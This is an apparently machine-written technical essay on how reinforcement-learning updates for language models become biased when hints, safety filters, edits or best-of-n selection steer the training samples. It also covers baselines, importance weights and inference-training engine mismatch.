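# What a Model Learns When Its Training Samples Were Secretly Steered by Another Process

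## Policies, samples and the ways another process can steer them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers developed the method largely on games and robots, but it is now also a standard stage in training large language models, which run chatbots and coding assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits the success of ChatGPT to a version in which the scores reflect human preferences.

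The usual algorithms treat the attempts a model learns from as the model's own, even though another process has often influenced them. A developer may add a hint to the prompt, a safety filter may replace a dangerous command with a harmless one, a reviewer may rewrite a line, or a script may discard all but the best of several attempts. Whether the model learns the steered behaviour, learns a distorted version of it or fails to learn it depends on how the steering worked and what the training code stored about it.

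### The policy and its update

The *policy*, written π, is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over its next action given what it has seen so far. For a language model, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action as the next token, a word or piece of a word. A *trajectory* τ is one complete run of states and actions, and R(τ) is its reward.

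A coding model might have to repair a date function that fails in some leap years. It can run commands in a terminal before submitting a patch. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. One attempt, from the first command to the submitted patch, is called a trajectory.

Training aims to raise the expected reward J, which is the average over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability p(τ) when the policy acts:

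J = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

The algorithm needs the gradient of J, written ∇J: the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that J rises fastest. The parameters affect the probabilities and leave the rewards alone, so ∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ). That sum runs over every patch the model could conceivably write, and nobody can compute it. The way out is an identity from calculus, ∇p = p ∇log p, which puts the probability back in front:

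∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ)

This is again an average weighted by p, so we can estimate it by sampling some attempts from the model and averaging R(τ) ∇log p(τ) over them. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the model's choices and terms for the environment's reactions, such as what the terminal prints. The environment's terms do not depend on the parameters, so their gradient is zero. The resulting method, which Williams published in 1992 as REINFORCE, raises the log-probability of every action in a sample in proportion to the sample's reward.

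The factor p(τ) appears nowhere in the training code. It enters through how often the policy produces each τ. Suppose the coding model writes a correct patch in 20 attempts out of 100 and a broken one in the other 80. The sum then weights them by 0.2 and 0.8. A hint in the prompt might raise the number of correct patches to 90 out of 100. The mean over samples would then use weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so it would no longer estimate ∇J, even though the training code is unchanged.

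In practice the update also subtracts a *baseline* b, a reference reward, often the average of a group of samples. The difference R − b is the *advantage*. Samples above the baseline become more likely and samples below it less likely. As Lambert explains, this makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its expected value alone, so long as b does not depend on the action in question. The reason is that probabilities always sum to one:

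Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

Here too, the weights have to be π. If the samples come from another distribution, the terms generally don't cancel, and the baseline itself pushes the model in some direction.

Two descendants of REINFORCE are common in language-model training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting a batch of samples and taking several gradient steps on it. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that produced the batch, so PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), where π_old is a frozen copy of the earlier policy. The ratio starts at 1. A sample with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above a limit, typically 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio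 falls below a limit, typically 0.8. PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network that predicts rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With eight attempts at the leap-year bug, two of them successful, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

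Both algorithms assume that the samples came from π_old. In *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of a software library for this kind of training, Li (2025) explains that standard PPO uses π_old both as the reference point for clipping and as the distribution that collected the data. The formula can still be computed if the samples came from a different distribution. Its denominator is the *recorded probability*, the number that the training code stores for a sample, which may differ from the probability with which the sample was actually generated.

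Learning from samples of the current policy is *on-policy* learning, and learning from samples of any other distribution is *off-policy*. Lambert describes REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO and their relatives as derived on-policy but usually slightly off-policy in practice. This happens when training takes several steps on one batch, or when the text is generated by a slightly outdated copy of the model or by software that rounds numbers differently. The resulting differences between the sampling distribution and the current policy are usually small and unwanted. A hint or a filter creates such a difference deliberately, and it can be much larger.

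### The sampler, and where steering acts on it

The *sampler*, μ, is the distribution the samples actually came from, including any steering. It is known in theoretical work as the behaviour policy. Li lists expert demonstrations and data filtering alongside rounding differences and outdated copies as reasons μ can differ from the policy, π. A *steering process* is anything outside the policy that changes which samples appear or survive, and an *uncorrected update* is a training step that treats the resulting samples as if π had produced them. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives a textbook correction, which weights each sample by the importance ratio π/μ and requires μ to give a nonzero probability to every sample that π could produce.

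*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) sorts outside influence on a learner by whether it enters through the agent's reward and state, its internal processing, or its choice of action. Changing the reward does not count as steering here, because it alters a sample's score, not the sample itself. For influence on sampling, language-model training needs a finer division, because outside processes also write parts of the text and choose among finished attempts. Four kinds of steering cover most cases, and the leap-year bug can illustrate all four.

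A developer can steer a model's samples by adding text to its context. Here, the developer adds a note to the prompt saying that the fault lies in the rule for century years, and a script deletes the note before training. If x is the original prompt, h the note and y the model's attempt, then the sampler is μ(y|x) = π(y|x, h). The sampler has the same weights as the policy π, but the note changes the distribution of its attempts. Some developers deliberately sample under one prompt and train under another, a technique called *recontextualization*.

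A safety filter can steer a model by changing a single action. For example, if the model issues a command that would delete the test folder, the filter might run a harmless directory listing instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three designs. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either a random choice or a fixed fallback. Projection picks the safe action closest to the unsafe one, which requires a measure of distance between actions. Masking removes unsafe actions from the available options before the model chooses.

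The same policy yields a different sampler under each design. Suppose the policy gives the deletion a probability of 30 percent and the listing 10 percent. If the listing is the fallback, it runs 40 percent of the time. If a mask instead sets the deletion's probability to zero and rescales the rest, the listing runs about 14 percent of the time (10/70).

A human supervisor who takes over the controls belongs in this group too. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put all such cases into one formal model. They call the policy the agent specifies its virtual policy and the policy the environment receives its empirical policy, which corresponds to μ here. Their definition also covers a robot's defective motor and the errors introduced when engineers compress a network to fit small hardware.

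Another process can steer a sample by **inserting text**. For example, a reviewer reads a half-written patch, replaces one line with a better one and lets the model continue. The tokens in that line come from the reviewer. Everything after it comes from π, but continues a text that the model might hardly ever have written by itself. The edit therefore changes μ both at the line and in every situation that follows from it. A formatting tag that the software forces into the output is a small example of the same thing.

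**Selecting whole samples** leaves each attempt as the model wrote it but changes which attempts reach the training set. Under *best-of-n*, the script draws n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. If a single attempt at the leap-year bug passes the tests a quarter of the time, the best of eight passes about 90 percent of the time, because the probability that all eight fail is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. If a filter instead keeps each attempt y with probability k(y), then μ(y|x) is proportional to π(y|x) k(y). Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one of the methods that *DeepSeekMath* compares, trains on only the outputs that reach the right answer. Other filters select for length, language or safety.

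A developer can use several of these at once. An attempt can be hinted, overridden and edited, then filtered, and μ is whatever comes out of the whole chain.

### What the training code stores

For learning, steering counts as secret when the formula that computes the gradient contains no term for it. This doesn't imply ill intent. The engineer who built the filter knows about it and may have documented it carefully.

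In the deletion example, the model proposed to delete the test folder, but the terminal ran a directory listing instead. The model then wrote a good patch, and the attempt earned a reward of 1. The training code can store the deletion step in three ways.

The record can store the *executed action*, which pairs the listing with the reward. An uncorrected update then makes the listing more likely at that point. The listing did run and the tests did pass, so the link between action and outcome is real. The error is in the frequency, because the listing appears in the data more often than the policy chose it.

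The training record can store the *proposed action*. If the policy tries to delete files and a filter lists them instead, the record pairs the deletion with the reward, and the update makes deletion more likely even though no deletion took place. This record fits the derivation of REINFORCE better than one that stores the executed action, because the proposed action did come from π. The filter becomes part of the environment, a terminal in which attempts to delete files produce a list of them. The update is right for that terminal, but removing the filter later changes the environment, and what the model learned may be bad there.

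Or the code can store *the steering itself*: the mask that applied, the hint, a marker on the reviewer's line, or the rule that picked the winner. The update can then take the steering into account, but it won't necessarily do so.

Krasowski and colleagues found versions of these records in the literature on safety filters. The first, which they call "naive", uses the proposed action with the reward for the executed one, and they expect it to suit on-policy algorithms. The second uses the executed action and should suit off-policy algorithms better, since that action did not come from the current policy. The third keeps the proposed action but subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter stepped in, so the reward carries a little information about the steering. The fourth uses two records of each unsafe proposal, one with the penalty and one with the executed action.

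The choice varies across the other kinds of steering. An edited line resembles the override in that the code can keep either the reviewer's line or the model's original, but the reward is for the patch with the reviewer's line in both cases. With a hint, the proposed and executed text are the same, so the only choice is whether to include the note in the stored prompt. With best-of-n, storing the proposals means keeping all eight attempts with their own rewards, which undoes the selection.

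Masking is the simplest case for seeing how storing the steering changes the update. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a policy with four actions, each with probability 0.25. The policy takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient on the four scores behind these probabilities is +0.75 for the chosen action and −0.25 for each of the others. If a mask rules out the third action, the remaining three have a probability of one third each. When the update includes the mask, the gradient is +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the third action's score does not change. If the code samples with the mask but computes the gradient without it, the third action still gets a gradient of −0.25, even though the policy could not have chosen it.

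Huang and Ontañón call this second procedure "naive" masking. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a paper on training agents for a real-time strategy game, uses the same label because the behaviour policy does not match the policy under training. In the safety-filter survey, however, "naive" refers to storing the proposed action.

Language-model training has its own ways of recording how samples were steered. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) describes a system that picks a conversational strategy from a fixed set of labels and then writes an utterance. A *loss mask* excludes the system's forced formatting tokens from the training loss. For the strategy labels, the code computes the old and new probabilities over the same restricted set, so both terms of their ratio include the restriction. The calculation can also account for selection. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning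 for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the distribution of the best-of-n winner as the policy to improve. The gradient then has the usual term for the winning attempt and a second term for possible attempts that would have outscored it.

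## What an uncorrected update pushes the model toward

For a policy with only a few possible actions, a short calculation gives the exact average effect of an uncorrected update. The calculation here uses a *softmax* policy, which keeps a score θ_j for each action and turns the scores into probabilities using π_j = exp(θ_j) / Σ exp(θ_k). Language models choose each token this way, from scores that the network computes. The derivative of log π_a with respect to θ_j is 1 − π_j if a = j and −π_j otherwise.

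The sampler produces action a with probability μ_a, and the training code multiplies the derivative by the advantage R_a − b. Averaging over the samples gives the expected change in θ_j, up to the learning rate:

g_j = μ_j(R_j − b) − π_j(E_μ[R] − b)

Here E_μ[R] is the average reward of the sampler's actions. The first term comes from the samples of action j. The second comes from the −π_j that every sample contributes, whichever action it contains.

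When training is on-policy, μ equals π, so the two terms in the baseline b cancel, leaving π_j(R_j − E_π[R]). An action's score then rises exactly when its reward is above the model's own average. When μ differs from π, b stays in the formula, so the choice of baseline affects where training ends.

Suppose the reward for the leap-year bug is now the share of tests that pass, and the model always writes one of three patches. The first rewrites the rule for century years and passes every test. The second adds a special case for a single year and passes half of them. The third breaks the function and passes none. The model writes them with probabilities π = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so its average reward is 0.25. With the developer's note about century years in the prompt, which is deleted before training, the probabilities become μ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the average reward rises to 0.8.

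| | Century rule | Special case | Broken function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| On-policy update | +0.075 | +0.075 | −0.15 |
| Steered update, b = 0.8 | +0.14 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Steered update, b = 0 | +0.62 | −0.14 | −0.48 |

The special case has a higher reward than the model's own average, so the on-policy update raises its score, but both steered updates wrongly lower it. Using the model's true average of 0.25 as the baseline b would not help, because the special case's update is −0.14 + 0.1b, which is negative for every baseline below 1.4. Weighting each sample by π/μ would recover the on-policy update, if the training code had the right μ.

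A biased update can still be useful. For a small step at the same learning rate, the steered update with b = 0.8 raises the model's expected reward about half as fast as the on-policy update. The steered update without a baseline raises it about three times as fast, largely because the update is four times as big. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) showed in *An operator view of policy gradient methods* that, whatever the current policy, the ideal samples for an uncorrected update come from the optimal policy. Nobody has that policy in advance, but sampling with a hint that gives away the solution may come close to it.

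### Without a baseline

With b = 0, the update is μ_j R_j − π_j E_μ[R]. Suppose the sampler stays fixed and no reward is negative. The score of action j rises while π_j is below μ_j R_j / E_μ[R] and falls while π_j is above it, so the policy settles at

π_j = μ_j R_j / E_μ[R]

An uncorrected update pushes the model toward the sampler's distribution with each action weighted by its reward. In the example, this target is (0.875, 0.125, 0), with an expected reward of 0.94, so the model ends up better than the steered samples it learned from, which averaged 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues describe REINFORCE itself as a step toward such a reward-weighted distribution. In on-policy training, the target improves with the policy after each step, but with a fixed sampler it stays the same, and the policy stops changing once it gets there.

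Now suppose all three patches pass every test. The on-policy update is zero on average, since no patch scores higher than the others. The uncorrected update is μ_j − π_j, or (+0.6, −0.1, −0.5), and it reaches zero only when the policy equals the sampler. The model therefore copies in full the shift toward the century rule that the note caused, although the reward doesn't favor that rule. It also copies anything else the note changed that the tests don't measure, such as the length of the patch or the tone of its comments.

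### With the average reward as the baseline

Setting b = E_μ[R] removes the second term and leaves μ_j(R_j − b). Subtracting GRPO's group average also removes the second term in expectation. With K attempts from the same sampler, the expected update before GRPO divides by the standard deviation is μ_j(R_j − b) times (K − 1)/K.

This baseline protects against plain copying. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. More generally, a trait uncorrelated with reward among the steered samples gets no push on average. Groups that mix hinted and unhinted samples lose this protection, because the hinted ones tend to score higher.

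The baseline also removes the current policy from the formula, so the updates don't shrink as training goes on. In the example, every step adds the same +0.14, −0.06 and −0.08 to the scores. After enough steps, the action with the largest μ_j(R_j − b) takes all the probability. That action is the best patch in this example, but it isn't always the best one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with rewards (0, 0.8, 1) and a sampler of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The sampler's average reward is 0.58, so the second action's score rises by 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 per step and the third's by 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. The policy converges to the second action, even though the third has a higher reward, because the sampler picks the second six times as often.

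Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, derived the end point for every baseline, again with a fixed sampler. Their theorem gives the following results when applied to the three patches.

| Baseline | End point of the policy |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.81, 0.15, 0.04) |
| 0 | (0.875, 0.125, 0) |
| 0.25 | (0.93, 0.07, 0) |
| 0.8 (the sampler's average) | (1, 0, 0) |
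| 1 | (0, 0, 1) |

As the baseline rises toward the sampler's average, fewer actions keep any probability, and at the average usually only one does. Above the average, the final policy depends on the starting policy. In the last row, the policy ends up with all its probability on the broken function, the worst patch. There b = 1, so no sample has a positive advantage and the model learns only from failures. The samples lower the broken function's score by 0.1 per step, but the second term of the formula raises each score by 0.2π_j, which is 0.12 for the broken function at its starting probability of 0.6. Its score rises on balance because the model writes it often and the steered samples seldom contain it.

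Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain the baseline's role differently in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. A baseline c adds the term −c·KL(μ‖π) to the loss that an uncorrected update minimizes, where the KL divergence measures how far the sampler's distribution μ is from the policy's distribution π. A negative baseline therefore pulls the policy toward the sampler, and a positive one pushes it away. With non-negative rewards and the average reward as the baseline, the policy is pulled toward the reward-weighted sampler and pushed away from the plain sampler with equal force. This removes the tendency to copy the sampler, but it also leaves the policy with no point at which it stops moving.

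Arnal and colleagues saw the sharp change in experiments, first in a test with 100 actions, random rewards, and a lopsided sampler whose average reward was about 0.54. Many actions kept some probability when the baseline was just below that value, but only one did when the baseline was at or above it. Expected reward never rose above about 0.89 with any baseline, although the best action was worth 0.999. They then trained Llama 8B on competition mathematics problems, using samples from an old copy of the model that they replaced every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the average reward as the baseline collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, with rewards of 1 and −1, made training more stable. Sampling from an old copy creates a milder mismatch than sampling with a hint, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't measure how much harm steering does.

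### Failures that keep counting

On-policy, the samples of a bad action j contribute π_j(R_j − b) to its score. This contribution shrinks as the model stops taking the action, because such samples become rare. With a fixed sampler, the contribution is μ_j(R_j − b), which does not shrink. In the example with b = 0.8, the score of the broken function falls by 0.08 per step whether the model writes it 60 percent of the time or once in a million attempts.

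Le Roux and colleagues show that, with rewards of +1 and −1, the uncorrected update maximizes the average of log π over the sampler's successes minus the average of log π over its failures. A logarithm has no lower bound, so the model can keep increasing this objective forever by driving the probability of a single failure toward zero. The scores then fall toward minus infinity, and in a network whose outputs share parameters, this damages other outputs too.

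According to *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the outcome of training on a frozen data set depends on how the total of its positive advantages compares in size with the total of its negative ones. If the positive total is larger, the policy can settle at a stable point, somewhat further from the failures than the successes alone would put it. If the totals are equal, the policy generally drifts without end. If the negative total is larger, no stable point exists. Subtracting the average reward always makes the totals equal (0.14 against 0.06 + 0.08 in the example), so a group-average baseline puts training exactly on the boundary between the other two cases.

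The size of the push also depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. In a softmax, the push on a sampled action's score is proportional to 1 − π_j, where π_j is the action's probability, so this factor never exceeds 1. For continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, such as a robot's motor commands, the push grows with the distance between the action and the policy's mean. Huo and colleagues show that repeated updates on one negative sample increase that distance geometrically.

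The remedy in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives successes their full weight, however unlikely they are under the model, but weights each failure by π/μ, capped at 1, so that a failure's influence vanishes as the model stops producing it. Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They drew 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and trained on them for one pass. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs lacked the phrase that introduces the answer. PPO made little progress because most samples soon fell outside its clipping range. The tapered method kept improving and also beat training on the successes alone.

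Failures are therefore useful as long as their effect is bounded. With the taper, accuracy peaked when successes had only 10 to 20 percent of the total weight. This fits Arnal and colleagues' advice to emphasize successes, since their method has no taper. *BAPO* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry for clipping limits. Including more low-probability tokens with positive advantages improved performance, while including more with negative advantages reduced it and made the outputs lose variety faster.

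The taper needs the probability with which the sampler actually produced each failure, but for steered samples, the training code no longer has that probability once the script has deleted the note.

### Group-relative REINFORCE as an off-policy method

Methods that use a group average work surprisingly well on stale samples. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the update can be derived without assuming anything about where the samples came from.

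They start from a cautious goal, which is to raise the expected reward while paying a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from the current policy π_t. The best policy for this goal is proportional to π_t(y) exp(r(y)/τ). It follows that the quantity

r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_t(y))

has the same value for every answer y. A natural loss takes pairs of sampled answers and penalizes the squared difference between their values. The last step is to compute the gradient of this loss at π = π_t, where all the logarithms are zero. Up to a constant, the result is the sum of (r_i − r̄)∇log π(y_i) over the group, where r̄ is the group's average reward. That is the group-relative update, and μ appears nowhere in the derivation.

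In the three-patch example with τ = 1, the policy that minimizes the loss is (0.20, 0.36, 0.44). It is the same for every sampler that covers all three patches, and it raises the special case from 0.30 to 0.36, as on-policy training would at first. But a single gradient step from steered samples lowers the special case's score by 0.06, because the sampler affects the direction of each step. REINFORCE takes one step and then starts again with a new π_t, so it never reaches the minimum. Yao and colleagues say that their analysis does not guarantee improvement or convergence.

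Their experiments indicate that clipping keeps such training stable by limiting the size of the change, while the reweighting contributes little. On GSM8K with a small Qwen model, GRPO and a simplified version without importance ratios in the gradient performed almost identically on stale samples, as long as both kept the clipping. Plain REINFORCE, which has no clipping, collapsed. The samples came from older versions of the model, so the result may not carry over to a sampler that differs as much as a hinted one.

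Keeping the KL penalty in the reward at every step, measured against a fixed reference policy, also gives training a stopping point. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) asked which uncorrected updates leave the optimal policy unchanged once training has reached it. For a broad class of updates, they found only two possibilities. One is to weight whole trajectories by importance ratios. The other is to subtract the KL penalty from each reward and use a suitable baseline, such as the group average of the penalized rewards. At the optimum, all penalized rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero whichever samples are used. With the original π as the reference and a penalty weight of 1, the three patches settle at the same (0.20, 0.36, 0.44).

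The guarantee applies only to the end point. Before training reaches it, the update can still differ from the on-policy gradient, and the sampler has to cover the answers in question. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the many training runs that omit the penalty, as Yao and colleagues did in their GRPO experiments.

### Steering applied again in every round

The sampler is fixed if a developer collects hinted attempts once and trains on them repeatedly. More often, the developer puts the hint in the prompt again each round, so the sampler changes along with the policy.

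Suppose the steering doubles the odds of some action, all rewards are equal, the update has no baseline, and the policy fully copies the sampler in every round. If the action starts at a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, its probability rises to 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67 over the first three rounds and reaches 0.996 after ten. If the first round's sampler were held fixed, the probability would stop at 0.33. When the steering is reapplied every round, the policy settles only once the steering no longer changes it. With a mask that removes one action, this happens after one round, because masking has no effect on a policy that never takes the action. With steering that multiplies the odds, the policy settles only when the probability reaches 1.

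*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for image generators. In its model, users choose one of several images with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the image's appeal, and the next generator trains on the chosen images. With many images to choose from, each round multiplies the probability of an image by exp(r) and rescales, so if one image's appeal is higher than another's by log 2, or about 0.69, its odds relative to the other double each round. After t rounds, the generator has the distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Developers normally set this weight to keep a model close to its starting point, but here it falls every round without anyone deciding that it should, and the generator ends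 up producing only the most appealing images.

Mixing in fixed data limits the drift. If half of the training data in every round comes from the original model, the probability of the action in the doubling example levels off at 0.37. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the distance from the reference distribution stays bounded in such mixtures, assuming that the selection follows the users' preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that if hostile selection works against those preferences, the expected reward may oscillate and miss its maximum.

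If all rewards are equal and the baseline is the average reward, the update is zero and the probability stays at 0.2 in every round. Unequal rewards bring the drift back, even without outside steering. Arnal and colleagues studied rounds in which each final policy becomes the next sampler. They found that with a baseline below the sampler's average reward, the expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and the probability concentrates exponentially fast on actions that share one reward level. That level is the highest only if the baseline is low enough. Otherwise, early rounds can eliminate good actions that the sampler rarely produced, and later rounds cannot recover them.

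### How large the bias can be

For language models, nobody can list all the actions, but the size of the bias still has a simple upper limit. Write A(y) for the advantage of an attempt y and s(y) for the gradient of log π(y). The uncorrected update differs from the on-policy one, computed with the same advantages, by

Σ (μ(y) − π(y)) A(y) s(y)

Suppose no advantage exceeds A_max in size and no gradient is longer than G. The length of the sum is then at most A_max·G·Σ|μ(y) − π(y)|. Half of that last sum is the *total variation distance* TV(μ, π), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. So

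bias ≤ 2 · A_max · G · TV(μ, π)

In the example with b = 0.8, the TV distance is 0.6, A_max is 0.8 and G is 1.12, so the bound is 1.08. The actual bias has length 0.17, well below the bound but nearly as long as the on-policy gradient (0.18). The bound guarantees that weak steering does little harm to a single update, but it doesn't give the direction of the bias. For a hint that changes almost every attempt, the TV distance is close to 1 and the bound rules out almost nothing.

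The bound grows with the number of tokens in an attempt. The gradient for an attempt of T tokens is the sum of T token gradients. If each has a length of at most L, the sum can be as long as L·T, and the bound becomes 2·A_max·L·T·TV. *When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?* (Torres, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller bound for hints and expert solutions, which grows only with √T. However, its proof limits the length of the summed gradient to L√T, which does not follow from the paper's assumption about single tokens.

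A small example shows the difference between a bound with √T and one with T. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and one parameter controls them all. Each token's gradient is then +½ or −½. The steering replaces one attempt in a hundred with a string of ones, and only that string has an advantage, equal to 1. TV is about 0.01 and the string's summed gradient is 50, so the bias is about 0.5. This exceeds the 0.1 that a bound with √T would allow, but is within the 1 that the bound with T allows. The proof has a second gap because it assumes that no advantage exceeds the largest reward. Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this assumption, as in the earlier GRPO example, where a reward of 1 had an advantage of 1.7.

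A square root is correct for a different measure of distance. When a model samples its own text, the token gradients are uncorrelated, so the mean squared length of their sum is at most L²T. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

bias ≤ A_max · L · √(T · χ²)

where χ² is the sum of (μ(y) − π(y))²/π(y) over all attempts. This measure explodes when the steering produces attempts that the model would almost never write, as in the string of ones. Long attempts are therefore less of a problem when the steering only shifts weight among things the model already does fairly often.

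Developers can estimate the total variation distance between π and μ from the samples themselves. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, note that the average of |π/μ − 1| over the sampler's outputs is twice this distance. They measured the ratio for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model run by two programs, one for generating text and one for training. Even without steering, the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05 for 11.5 percent of tokens. The estimate requires the true μ in the denominator. If the code instead records the probability of each attempt under the prompt without the note, it compares π with itself, and the estimated distance is about zero however strong the steering was.

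## Why importance weights miss the steering, and how far they can correct it

If the training code has the sampler's true probabilities, one multiplication removes the bias. The code weights each sample by the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y). For any quantity f(y) that the update averages, such as the advantage times the gradient of log π, the sampler's probability then cancels:

E_μ[(π/μ) f] = Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · f(y) = Σ π(y) f(y) = E_π[f]

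In the three-patch example, the developer's note changes the probabilities from (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The weights are therefore 1/7 for the century rule, 1.5 for the special case and 6 for the broken function. The weighted average reward of the hinted attempts is 0.25, the same as the model's own average, and the weighted update equals the on-policy update. Any fixed baseline also cancels, as it does in on-policy training.

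For an attempt with many steps, the ratio is a product. As Li shows, the probabilities of the environment's reactions appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, which leaves

w = Π π(a_t|s_t) / μ(a_t|s_t)

The code has to treat this weight as a constant. If it also differentiates the weight, the gradient gains an extra term, log π · ∇w, and the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward.

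### A denominator without the steering

Real training code often divides by something other than μ. In a common design, one program generates the attempts, and the trainer runs its own copy of the model over the stored text and saves the probabilities as π_old. Before the first gradient step, the current policy still equals π_old, so every ratio is exactly 1, even for hinted patches whose correct weight would be 1/7 or 6. After that, the ratios change, but they measure only how far the policy has moved from π_old. PPO's clipping limits this movement but doesn't correct the original bias.

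The verl library, which Li documents, keeps three policies apart: π_rollout generated the samples, π_old is the reference point for clipping, and π_θ is the current policy. The full ratio then splits into two factors:

π_θ/π_rollout = (π_old/π_rollout) × (π_θ/π_old)

PPO's usual ratio is only the second factor. In decoupled mode, which follows a 2021 proposal by Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, verl also computes the first factor and multiplies the clipped loss by it. In bypass mode, verl sets π_old equal to π_rollout, so a single ratio covers both factors. Li describes leaving out π_rollout as a common implementation mistake and a key cause of unstable training.

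Both modes rely on the probability that the generating program reports for π_rollout, which may not account for the steering. With a hint, the program computes probabilities with the hint in the prompt, so they describe μ if the code keeps them. With best-of-eight selection, the program reports the probability of generating an attempt once, which differs from the probability that the attempt is selected.

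The safety filter that turns deletions into directory listings causes the same problem by raising the probability of a listing from 10 to 40 percent. If the code stores executed actions, the correct weight for a listing is 10/40, or 0.25. But the code uses the model's own probability of 10 percent in both the numerator and the denominator, so it computes a weight of 1. Weighting also can't correct for the missing deletions, because they never appear among the executed actions.

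### Two programs running the same model

Researchers have measured the effect of a wrong denominator most closely in an accidental case. Language-model training usually generates text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and computes gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. Although both engines load the same parameters, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0.

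The differences start with rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the result depends on the order of the additions, and each engine uses an order that suits its hardware. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, a tiny difference can change which subnetworks process the token and so change the output a lot. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that the mismatch appears even right after the engines synchronize their parameters.

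Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) saw four GRPO runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model collapse. Some of these runs took only one gradient step per batch, so outdated samples could not explain their collapse, but causes other than the engine mismatch could have contributed. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the mismatch with VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. It compares two runs that trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with plain REINFORCE, one using vLLM and the other VeXact. The vLLM run improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26. With VeXact, the reward kept rising and reached 0.75.

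The same researchers then compared two denominators of the importance weight in GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and a recomputed π_old as the denominator, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, recovered for a while and later dropped to almost zero. With vLLM's own probabilities as the denominator, it fell to about 0.4 but stayed above zero.

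The second failure occurred even though the denominator was correct. The researchers attribute it to the gradient, which the trainer computes for its own version of the model, while vLLM's version uses the resulting update. A correct weight makes the samples representative of the trainer's policy, but it doesn't make the two programs compute the same policy. In a separate test, 17.3 percent of token log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage after an update. With VeXact, all of them moved in the right direction.

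Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed *truncated importance sampling* as a remedy. The code keeps the probability that the inference engine assigned to each token and multiplies the token's loss by

min(π_old/π_rollout, C)

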